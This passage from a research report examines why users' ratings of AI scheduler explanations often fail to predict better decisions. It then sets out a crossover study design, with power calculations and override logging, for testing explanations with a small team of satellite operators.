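| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | Accepts the schedule in both cases |

The explanation reduces overreliance only in the second case. In the first it saves time, and in the third it changes nothing, although the operator might still rate it as helpful. If an undetected fault wasted two hours, the check would be worth 24 minutes, and the operator would check in all three cases, even without an explanation.

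A study could separately vary how long checking takes and how serious it is to miss a fault. If this account is right, the explanation should have an effect only in the conditions where the table predicts one. However, operators may not weigh these factors so carefully. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people avoid demanding thought even in medical diagnosis, where mistakes have serious consequences.

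#### The explanation does not help people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify whether the AI's answer is correct. Many explanations describe how the AI reached its answer but don't let people verify it. For example, knowing which words made an AI classify a beer review as positive doesn't settle whether the reviewer liked the beer. Fok and Weld also think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

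Even when people can check an explanation, they may not make the effort. One of Buçinca and colleagues' ingredient lists named avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets, a mistake anyone could see by comparing the list with the photograph. Yet when the AI was wrong, people with ingredient lists gave the right answer only 48% of the time. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 17% of the people who mentioned using explanations of reviews said they had used them to check the AI, compared with 2% for the logic questions. The researchers suggest that the written arguments for the logic questions took more effort to check than the highlighted words in the reviews.

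To separate the two causes, researchers could have every operator answer a short question about the explanation before accepting a schedule. If operators then catch more faults, they had been ignoring useful information. If they read the explanation carefully and still miss the faults, it probably doesn't contain what they need. In that case, they would do better with an explanation of the same length that includes a figure they can check against their own knowledge.

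#### The user cannot act on the cause

An operator may understand why a request failed but have no way to change the outcome. For example, if a satellite never passes over a target before the deadline, the operator may find that explanation clear and satisfying but can't use it to raise the schedule score unless the customer accepts another date.

In control rooms, ratings and effects may often diverge because operators lack the power to act on an explanation. This cannot explain the results with food, reviews or plan goals, because those participants were always free to choose a different answer or tick different goals. Researchers could test it by giving everybody the same explanation, for instance that a request needs 0.1 GB of the storage reserve, and allowing only half of them to change the reserve. If the power to act matters, both groups will rate the explanation about equally, but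 it will improve schedules only in the group that can change the reserve.

### Checking a correction by running the scheduler again

Participants who classified reviews or plates could not try out an answer before giving it. Operators can often test a change to a schedule by running the scheduler again and checking whether the missing request now fits. Fok and Weld's objection therefore applies less to a proposed correction than to most AI advice.

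In the storage example, the operator who read that A conflicts with B dropped B and got a schedule with only A in it, worth 5 points instead of 7. If this happens in a trial run, the operator can restore B and keep the original schedule, wasting a minute rather than losing 2 points. But this works only if the operator looks at the score of the whole schedule, because someone who checks only whether A got in will think the correction succeeded.

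People also need explanations less when trial runs are quick. In the experiments on conflicts between goals, people without explanations could find conflicts by trial and error, and in the rover task they almost caught up with those who had explanations. Trial and error becomes less effective as the number of goals grows. With 19 goals, there are more than 500,000 combinations, and a person who tries one every 30 seconds can test only 30 in 15 minutes. Explanations should therefore help most when runs are slow or there are many possible corrections. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people different limits on the number of runs, with and without explanations.

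A new run cannot reveal a mistake in the figures that the scheduler uses. If B needs 0.7 GB and the scheduler assumes 0.8 GB, every run will indicate that A and B don't fit together. After several runs, the operator may even become more confident in the wrong figure. To find the mistake, the operator has to check information outside the scheduler, such as the size of earlier images, which takes effort that people tend to avoid. A new run also can't show whether another mission will agree to a change.

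These reasons for the divergence apply to different parts of the work. Operators can easily check that a correction fits the model, but they may not bother to check the model's estimates. Fluent wording could mislead them about both, though a failed run will soon expose a false claim about what fits. Operators' lack of control over the cause probably matters more here than in the laboratory, because they depend on orbits, customers and other missions.

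### What a null result may miss

Some of the apparent gap between ratings and results may come from poor measurement. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) point out that some experiments estimated accuracy from 500 images and others from as few as 15. If each person's score depends heavily on luck, ratings will correlate only weakly with scores even if people judge explanations well:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of scores)

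Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people. Suppose the true correlation between ratings and performance is 0.5, the ratings have a reliability of 0.86, and the performance scores have a reliability of only 0.4 because they come from a few schedules. The observed correlation will be about 0.29. A researcher who ignored reliability would underestimate how well ratings predict performance.

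Small experiments can also miss small benefits. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting Haag's average effect of 0.09. If a typical experiment finds no significant difference, that is therefore only weak evidence against an effect of this size. But noise is not a good explanation for Bansal and colleagues' result with beer reviews, where the interval was narrow, or for the experiment with food, where people caught significantly fewer errors with the explanation they preferred.

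The choice of task can also hide a benefit. People judged most beer and book reviews correctly without help, so they had limited room to improve. *Explain To Decide* (2023) adds that people and the AI should make different errors. If both fail on the same cases, nobody can correct the AI, and an explanation may not change that. This matters less when operators know facts that the scheduler lacks.

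Participants also had little time to learn. The review experiments took 13 minutes on average and the food experiment took 10. In the kitchen game, people needed several rounds before they benefited from a good but surprising tip. Haag excluded experiments in which people received explanations only after a task, to help them with the next one, and *AutoAnalysis* does not cover long-term learning or the loss of skills. So the small average effect is not evidence that explanations fail to teach. To test whether they teach, researchers could let some operators use explanations for several weeks, then take the explanations away and compare everyone's repairs on new schedules. Operators who had explanations might do better because they had learned the usual conflicts, or worse because they had stopped looking for conflicts themselves.

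Most participants in these experiments were online workers, who may have less reason to engage with an explanation than professionals do. *AutoAnalysis* found that such workers gained less from AI help than other people did. An earlier analysis by the same team found no significant difference between types of participant, so this question too needs a direct test.

#### Benefits outside the score

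A high rating may reflect a benefit that the experiment did not measure. Some participants in Bansal and colleagues' study said that highlighted words let them read the reviews faster, but the researchers did not analyse speed. Operators may also value an explanation because they need to tell a customer why an image will be late, even when they cannot improve the schedule. Researchers can measure this benefit by recording how often customers accept the reason, or how long mission teams take to agree on a change.

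Ratings may also predict whether anybody will use a tool. If people can choose whether to open the explanations, the average benefit depends on how often they do:

average benefit = share of schedules on which people use the explanations × benefit per use

An explanation that adds 2 points when operators read it, but that they read on only 20% of schedules, adds 0.4 points on average. One that adds 1 point and is read on 70% of schedules adds 0.7, so it is the better choice, even though the other would have scored higher in a study that made everyone read the explanations. But ratings after a short session are only an indirect sign of later use. Once a tool is in service, its records can show how often people open the explanations.

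These are good reasons to keep asking for ratings, and Buçinca and colleagues also recommend using them alongside measures of performance. But these reasons don't justify treating a high rating as evidence that operators make better corrections. An explanation that helps operators answer customers may be worth having, but its designers should then claim and measure that benefit.

### Help that people do not like

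People also sometimes undervalue explanations that help them. The similar plates helped people catch the AI's errors, although most people preferred the ingredient lists. In the kitchen game, the most useful tip was less popular than a worse one from earlier players. In Bansal and colleagues' study, people generally gave low ratings to explanations that argued for both of the AI's two most likely answers. When the AI was unsure, these explanations made people less likely to follow its advice, as a designer would want. They didn't make final decisions significantly more accurate, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one.

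Operators may dislike such help because it adds work or contradicts their first impression. In the storage example, the explanation that gives the size of each request is longer and less tidy than "there is too little storage for A". If the developers kept only the version operators preferred, they might remove the one that reveals the error in the figure for B.

The less popular explanation can still be the worse choice, depending on how often the AI is wrong. In the food experiment, the similar plates raised accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong, while the ingredient lists raised it by 3 points when the AI was right. If these differences held at other error rates, the similar plates would produce more correct decisions only when the AI was wrong more than one time in six. With a more reliable AI, the popular lists would do slightly better, unless accepting a wrong recommendation did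 much more harm than rejecting a right one. The 3-point difference could easily be chance, so the threshold is only a rough guide. Even so, a rating and a single accuracy figure are not enough to choose between two explanations.

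## How to run a study with few qualified operators

The main online experiments on plan explanations had 50 or more people in each group. A company that flies imaging satellites may have only a dozen operators who know its scheduler, and they are also busy running the satellites. Twelve are enough for a useful study if each works under every condition and the study doesn't need to detect small effects. The following protocol takes about nine hours of each operator's time: one for an interview, two for training and six across three test sessions.

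### What operators can change and what they do now

Before writing any tests, a researcher should go through some recent refusals, perhaps 40, with the operators who dealt with them. For each one, the researcher records whether the operator accepted the refusal, changed a priority, tolerated more forecast cloud, released part of the storage reserve, asked for another ground contact or called the customer. The researcher also notes who had to approve each change and how long it took.

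The interview answers determine which repairs the study should allow. If only the spacecraft engineers may release storage, a scenario that can only be fixed that way tests the operators' authority instead of their understanding. The interviews also show which documents and tools operators consult today, and operators should keep all of them throughout the study. Otherwise the explanation may look useful only because it replaces something the researchers took away.

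The 40 cases also give a first estimate of how much explanations could improve schedules. Suppose no better schedule existed in 34 of them, and operators found the better schedule in five of the other six. An explanation could then have improved only one of the 40 schedules, and the company would do better to study whether explanations save time.

### Scenarios with known answers

Each scenario contains a list of requests, the scheduler's proposed schedule and a folder of the notices and messages an operator would normally have. A supervisor and a retired planner, neither of whom takes part in the study, can write the scenarios from past incidents. They need to write three sets of 12 scenarios.

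| Type of scenario | Number per set | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound schedule | 5 | A is missing because B and C are worth more together | Accept it |
| Missing or outdated constraint | 3 | The model still has B at 0.8 GB, but B now needs 0.7 GB | Correct the figure and run the scheduler again |
| Wrong priority | 2 | Somebody entered an urgent flood image as routine | Correct the priority and run the scheduler again |
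| Wrong explanation | 2 | The text blames storage, but the real obstacle is a closed ground station | Disregard the text and judge the schedule |

In the first three types, the explanation is faithful to the scheduler's model, even where the model is wrong about the satellite. In the fourth, the writers replace the true cause with a false one. They should use the solver to confirm that removing the false cause would not get the request into the schedule. One of the two schedules of this type should be sound and the other faulty, because a false explanation can lead the operator to change a sound schedule needlessly or to look for the wrong fault in a faulty one.

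The cases with false explanations should come at the end of a session, because an operator who catches one may distrust the next explanation even if it is true. Since each operator sees explanations in only one of the three sessions, this order keeps the false explanations from affecting how operators respond to the true ones.

Operators also need enough evidence to find each fault. For the outdated storage figure, the folder could list the sizes of B's last five images among a dozen irrelevant items. Without it, the result would depend on which operators remembered B. A third expert should then solve every scenario without seeing the answers, and the writers should drop any scenario whose answer the experts dispute.

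Practising professionals will work through scenarios of this kind. *Real-time schedule adjustment decisions* describes an experiment in which managers from a McDonald's franchise adjusted staff schedules in a fixed set of test scenarios, measured primarily by profitability. Senior managers of a store with more part-time staff made more adjustments than junior managers and slightly higher profits. Experience may matter for satellite operators too, so the design should balance it.

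Half the schedules in each set are faulty, far more than operators would see at work, because a realistic share would make the study too long. If one schedule in 20 were faulty and each took eight minutes, an operator would need more than 13 hours to see five faulty schedules. Researchers should tell the operators that some schedules and some explanations contain errors, but not how many. The operators will probably search harder for errors than usual, but they will do so in every condition.

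The three sets must be equally difficult. Each scenario in one set needs a counterpart in the other two with the same kind of fault, number of minimal conflicts and number of points at stake, but with different targets, customers and times. Eifler and colleagues used small test runs to adjust their tasks and found only a narrow range between too easy and too hard. The company can do its test runs with trainees and engineers from other teams, so that none of the twelve operators sees a scenario before the study.

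### Three versions of the screen

Every operator works with three versions of the screen. One shows the schedule alone, one adds the explanation, and one adds a kind of placebo, a text of the same length with no diagnostic information.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Explanation and schedule alone | The whole effect of adding the explanation |
| Placebo text and schedule alone | The effect of having more to read, such as a longer look at the schedule |
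| Explanation and placebo text | The effect of the diagnostic information |

The difference between the schedule alone and the explanation is the sum of the other two differences. If operators lose an average of 4.0 points per scenario with the schedule alone, 3.7 with the placebo and 2.8 with the explanation, the explanation reduces the average loss by 1.2 points. Having something to read accounts for 0.3 of those points, and the information in the explanation accounts for 0.9.

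The company mainly needs the first comparison, because it has to decide whether to add explanations to the current tool. The comparison with the placebo would help it decide what the explanations should contain. If most of the benefit came from slowing operators down, a cheaper reminder to check the figures might work as well.

The placebo has to be true and look relevant, or operators will stop reading it after the second scenario. It could restate in sentences the start times already on the screen, but it must not list what the scheduler takes into account. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a study by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) of people who predicted demand with an algorithm's help. Just telling them which inputs the algorithm considered helped them judge when their own information justified departing from its advice. For an operator,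 a sentence such as "the scheduler does not consider station closures" could be the most useful one on the page.

Researchers can first test the placebo on lay participants by asking them to name the cause of a refusal. People who read the placebo should do no better than people who read nothing.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports the same three-way comparison with language-model agents instead of people. Real planning information raised the agents' success rate by 7.2 percentage points over shuffled information (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). Shuffled information raised it by 1.9 points over minimal context (interval −3.5 to 7.1). The second interval includes zero but also an effect about as large as the first, so the shuffled text may still have had an effect. A study with twelve operators will estimate its placebo's effect even less precisely.

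#### The same freedom to run the scheduler again

New runs must have the same time limit, speed and maximum number in all three versions. Operators can find conflicts by trial and error, so extra runs help them. If only the version with explanations allowed extra runs, nobody could tell whether operators had learned from the text or from the runs. The limits and speed should match those in the control room, so a run that takes a minute there should take a minute in the study.

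Operators can use different numbers of runs. An operator who understands a conflict from the explanation may need one run where a colleague needs four. Adjusting the results for the number of runs would remove this saving, which is part of the benefit the study is meant to measure.

In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025), 28 employees of the software company Terranova corrected schedules for field workers. They answered half of the questions by hand and half with a tool that checks changes and gives argument-based explanations of whether they are good. They were faster and more accurate with the tool, which is encouraging evidence from people who know the business. But the study introduced the checks and the explanations together, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. A tool that only marked each change as good or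 bad might have helped nearly as much.

### Who sees which version, and when

In a crossover design, every participant works under every condition, and the order differs between participants. There are six possible orders for three conditions, so two of the twelve operators follow each order.

| Operators | Session 1, scenario set 1 | Session 2, scenario set 2 | Session 3, scenario set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
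| 1 and 2 | Alone | Explanation | Placebo |
| 3 and 4 | Alone | Placebo | Explanation |
| 5 and 6 | Explanation | Alone | Placebo |
| 7 and 8 | Explanation | Placebo | Alone |
| 9 and 10 | Placebo | Alone | Explanation |
| 11 and 12 | Placebo | Explanation | Alone |

Counterbalancing varies the order in which operators use the versions. Each version appears four times in each session, so practice, fatigue and scenario difficulty are spread equally across the versions. Each version also comes directly after each of the others equally often. To balance experience, the researchers can divide the team into a more experienced and a less experienced half, then randomly assign one operator from each half to each order.

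All operators work on the same set in each session, and sessions are a week or two apart. The researchers then cannot separate the effect of practice from the difficulty of the sets, but they don't need to. Using the same order for everyone also limits leaks. If the order varied, an operator who had finished a set could tell the answers to a colleague who had not started it.

Counterbalancing does not remove lasting effects of the explanation. An operator who learns from it that two ground contacts often clash will still know this a week later, when working with the schedule alone. Suppose the explanation saves 2 points while it is on the screen, and the operator keeps 0.8 points of this benefit afterwards. Half the operators see the explanation before they work with the schedule alone, so their measured difference is only 1.2 points. The average over all twelve operators is then 1.6 points,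 which understates the true benefit by a fifth.

A longer break between sessions would not solve this problem, because nobody wants operators to forget what they have learned. Analyzing only the first session would avoid it, but that would compare four operators with four others and could reliably detect only differences of about 2.4 standard deviations or more. It is better to accept that the design probably underestimates the benefit of explanations that teach.

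#### Training before assignment

Operators who are still learning the screen will do badly with whichever version they see first. All twelve should therefore practise with all three versions before the first session, until they meet a set standard. The standard could be to repair four out of five practice faults within the time limit and correctly define each term used in the explanations. Some of the Perseverance planners did not know the terms that Crosscheck used. Without checking for this, researchers could conclude that an explanation was useless when the operators did not know its vocabulary.

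Operators should complete training before random assignment, so that losing those who cannot reach the standard cannot bias the comparison between versions. The practice faults should not resemble the test faults, or the training will teach all the operators what the explanations were supposed to teach.

### What twelve operators can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. They express the size as a standardised difference, d, measured in standard deviations of people's scores.

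To detect an effect of d = 0.5 with two separate groups, researchers need 64 people in each group. With six operators in each group, they could detect only an effect of about d = 1.8 or more, which is so large that the company would probably notice it without a study.

A crossover compares each operator with themselves, so what counts is how much the differences vary from one operator to another. The paired effect is

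dz = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

If the scores vary equally in both conditions and have a correlation of r across operators, the variance of the differences is 2(1 − r) times the variance of the scores. This gives

dz = d / √(2(1 − r))

When r is 0.5, dz equals d. Detecting a paired effect of 0.5 takes 34 people. With twelve, the smallest paired effect that a study can detect with 80% power is about 0.9:

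dz ≈ (2.20 + 0.88) / √12 ≈ 0.89

With twelve pairs, the threshold for significance is 2.20, and a margin of 0.88 above it gives an 80% chance of passing. The correlation then determines how large an effect this is in ordinary terms.

| Correlation r | dz if d is 0.5 | Operators needed to detect it | Smallest d that twelve can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 53 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 34 | 0.89 |
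| 0.8 | 0.79 | 15 | 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.8 would mean that operators who do well with one version nearly always do well with the other. The company should not assume a correlation this high when planning the study. If the explanation helps novices a lot and experts not at all, the correlation falls and the study loses power.

#### What more scenarios add

Each operator's average becomes more reliable as the number of scenarios grows. If an operator works on k scenarios in each condition, then

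variance of the measured benefits = variance of the true benefits + 2 × (variance from scenario to scenario) / k

Suppose the true benefit of explanations varies between operators with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each operator's results vary by 4 points from scenario to scenario.

| Scenarios per condition | Standard deviation of the measured benefits | Smallest average benefit that twelve can detect |
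|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 1.61 points | 1.4 points |
| 40 | 1.34 points | 1.2 points |
| Unlimited | 1.00 point | 0.9 points |

Doubling the number from 10 to 20 helps, but even an unlimited number would not remove the true differences between operators. Long sessions also tire operators, so going from 20 to 40 would probably help less than the table shows.

A mixed-effects model uses every result instead of one average per operator. It treats the points lost in each scenario as the sum of the effect of the version, the difficulty of the scenario, the operator's usual level, the operator's own response to the version, and random variation. The model can therefore account for differences in difficulty between scenarios and use the remaining sessions of an operator who missed one.

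Ten scenarios with each of twelve operators give 120 results per version, but those results still come from only twelve people. If researchers treated them as independent, they would believe the study could detect a paired effect of about 0.26, when it could only detect one of 0.9. They would make much the same mistake if their statistical model left out differences in how operators respond to each version. Even a model that includes those differences can estimate their size only very roughly from twelve people.

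If the twelve operators are the whole team and the company only wants to know whether explanations help them, the differences between them no longer add uncertainty to the average, because they are not a sample from a larger group. The researchers still have to generalise from the test scenarios to future schedules. The result would also be weak evidence about another company's operators, or about this team after half of it has changed.

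### The analysis

The researchers should write down the analysis before the first session, including a single primary outcome. A suitable one is the average number of points lost:

points lost = best possible score − score of the submitted schedule

The writers calculate both scores from the true figures. An operator who accepts a sound schedule loses no points, and one who changes it needlessly loses as many points as the change takes off the score. If the writers set the values so that accepting any faulty schedule loses 10 points, an operator who accepts everything will lose 5 points on average when half the schedules are faulty.

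The primary comparison uses the ten scenarios in each set that have faithful explanations. A separate analysis covers the two with false explanations, because the experimenters chose their share of the set, and that share doesn't indicate how often a real tool's explanations would be false. Comparing operators who saw the false explanations with operators who saw the same schedules without them shows how much harm the explanations did.

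The other measures, such as hit rate, false-alarm rate, time and workload, are secondary. Researchers who test ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one significant result even if the explanation does nothing. The secondary measures still help interpret the primary one, and the company can combine the hit and false-alarm rates with its own fault frequency from the interviews.

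Every session counts under the version the operator was assigned. Operators who never read the explanation stay in the explanation condition, because removing them from only that condition can create a difference where none exists. How often operators read the explanation is worth reporting separately. If time runs out, the last saved schedule counts as the submission.

#### Reading the result

If the explanation saves an average of 1.2 points and the operators' differences have a standard deviation of 2.05, then

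standard error = 2.05 / √12 ≈ 0.59

95% interval = 1.2 ± 2.20 × 0.59 ≈ −0.1 to 2.5

The p-value is about 0.07, so the result is not significant, but this does not mean that the explanation doesn't help. A benefit of 2 points fits the data well, while a loss of 1 point fits poorly. The company should decide in advance how large a benefit would justify the cost of the tool. If that threshold is half a point, this result favours the tool but is not conclusive.

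If the true benefit were 1.2 points, a study of this size would find a significant difference less than half the time. With this standard deviation, only a measured benefit above 1.3 points would count as significant, so a significant result would exaggerate the true benefit. A company that acts only on significant results from small studies will often get less benefit than it expected.

With so few people, the researchers can publish all twelve differences. Readers can then tell whether ten operators improved by about a point each or one improved by 12 points while the others stayed the same, two results with similar averages. A sign test, which counts only how many people improved, gives a p-value of about 0.04 if ten of the twelve did better with the explanation.

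#### Ratings after performance

Operators should fill in the questionnaires on satisfaction, trust and workload at the end of each session, before they learn how well they did. Asking them earlier whether the explanations are trustworthy could make them check the explanations more closely. An operator who has just heard that an explanation led to four repairs would probably rate it higher than one who has used it but hasn't heard the results.

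Interviews should wait until after the third session. During the Neptune rehearsal, Castano and colleagues encouraged participants to stop and discuss the tools as they worked, and had them answer survey questions in a journal each day. This suited a study meant to find design problems. In an experiment, such a discussion could itself serve as an explanation, and its benefit would carry over into the next session.

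### A larger study with lay participants

A study with twelve operators cannot show why an explanation works, because testing each further question would mean dividing a sample that is already too small. Lay participants can help here because they are cheap enough to recruit for separate groups. Using separate groups also avoids the effects that carry over from one condition to the next in a crossover design.

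Participants who are not qualified operators are well suited to testing whether an explanation helps people notice a wrong figure only if they have the relevant fact. Researchers can simplify the scenarios and randomly assign participants to four groups. Two groups read the explanation and two read the placebo text, and one group in each pair has the fact in its folder.

Testing whether the fact changes the explanation's effect takes four times as many participants as testing for a difference of the same size between two groups. To detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between the explanation's effects with and without the fact, researchers need about 128 people in each of the four groups, or 512 in total. Eifler and colleagues paid each participant at most £7.50. At that rate, 512 participants would cost £3,840, which may well be less than the cost of 108 hours of the operators'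 time.

The lay study should come first. It can expose confusing wording and unsolvable scenarios before they take up operators' time. If the explanation makes lay participants accept more faulty schedules even when they have the fact, the company may want to redesign it before testing it on anyone else.

The oper
ator study then tests whether the effect holds for people who already know many of the conflicts and have their own habits of checking. Its result will be much less precise, so the two studies can seem to disagree when they don't. For example, if the explanation saves lay participants 0.8 points and the operators' interval runs from −0.1 to 2.5, the operators' results are compatible with the same benefit. Researchers should report the two groups separately, because a pooled result would almost entirely reflect the lay participants.

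### Follow-up in service

Six hours of testing cannot show whether operators still read explanations after six months, or whether they pass what they learn to colleagues. If the results justify using the tool, the company can study both questions by introducing it in stages. The company divides the operators at random into three groups of four, preferably by shift so that people who work together are in the same group. All groups work without explanations for two months, then the first group starts receiving them in month 3, the second in month 5 and the third in month 7.

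The company then compares groups with and without explanations in the same month. If it only compared scores before and after, it might credit the explanations for a gain that had another cause, such as a new satellite in month 4 that raised everyone's schedule scores. With only three groups, the result will be rough. Operators may also describe the explanations to colleagues in other groups, which would make the benefit look smaller.

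#### A model from retail

Research on retailers offers a good model for measuring overrides at work. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied merchants at a car-parts retailer who could override a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased it for growth-stage products and reduced it for mature and declining ones.

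A later experiment in the same trade had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, and profits rose by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone. This may be because correcting an input lets the algorithm calculate the consequences, whereas overriding its decision does not, though the experiments may also have differed in other ways. Even so, this possibility is a good reason for a satellite company to record separately whether an operator corrected an estimate or forced an activity into the schedule.

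The later experiment involved only 24 merchants but 17,476 products, according to a web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues. The researchers divided the products between automation and human adjustment, so the same merchant could adjust some forecasts and not others. A company with few operators can similarly switch explanations on and off at random, but it should do so for whole planning days rather than single requests. Requests in the same schedule compete for storage and contacts, so an explanation that helps an operator fit in one request could push out another that had no explanation, and the comparison would count the benefit twice.

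Companies have varied explanations at work before. Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on loan applications, also described in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in which they varied whether evaluators learned the algorithm's rationale and how much information evaluators had. In all four combinations, evaluators and the algorithm together did better than either alone. The gains were larger when evaluators used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output to override flawed recommendations.

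#### What to record about each override

For every override, the log should keep the scheduler's original proposal, the operator's change, the reason for it and whether the operator had opened the explanation. Operators will give a reason more often if they can pick from a short menu than if they have to type one. The company should also record the schedules that operators accept unchanged, since some of them contain faults the operators missed.

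The number of overrides alone is a poor measure of their benefit. In the retail experiment, merchants changed the forecasts of 82% of established products with high margins and 79% of those with low margins. Allowing adjustments raised profits on the high-margin products but made no significant difference on the low-margin ones. Across all products, the fifth with the highest margins accounted for 97% of the net benefit, and adjustments reduced profits on some less profitable products. Most of the benefit from satellite operators' overrides might likewise come from a few valuable orders, so the log should include each order's value to let the company check.

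Staff schedules are more like satellite schedules than car parts are. In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) examines how store managers can raise productivity by overriding a tool that forecasts demand and schedules employees. Since overrides are not always a sign of stubbornness, a company shouldn't make reducing them the goal of its explanations.

The company can often tell later whether an override was right, once it knows the actual cloud cover and image sizes. It can then replay the scheduler's original proposal with these figures and compare its score with that of the schedule the satellite carried out. The replay will lack sizes for images the satellite never took, but the company can estimate some of them from similar images.

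For corrected estimates there is a more direct check. If B turns out to need 0.72 GB, the scheduler's 0.8 was off by 0.08 and the operator's 0.7 by only 0.02. Over many estimates, Kesavan and colleagues give the effect of such adjustments on the variance of the errors as

change in error variance = variance of the adjustments + 2 × covariance of the adjustments with the original errors

Every adjustment adds some error, which is the first term. Adjustments improve the estimates only if they offset enough of the original error to make the second term negative and larger in size than the first. For the merchants, the first term was 2,361 and the second was −4,130, so their knowledge removed considerably more error than it added. A satellite company could calculate the same terms with and without explanations. If explanations help operators recognise bad estimates, the second term should become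 more negative. If they only encourage operators to change more figures, the first term will grow and the second will hardly change.

Better estimates don't guarantee better schedules. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele found that more accurate forecasts don't necessarily bring more profit. Similarly, correcting the size of an image makes no difference to a satellite with storage to spare. The company should therefore keep the schedule score as the main outcome in service too, and use the accuracy of the estimates to find out why the score changed.
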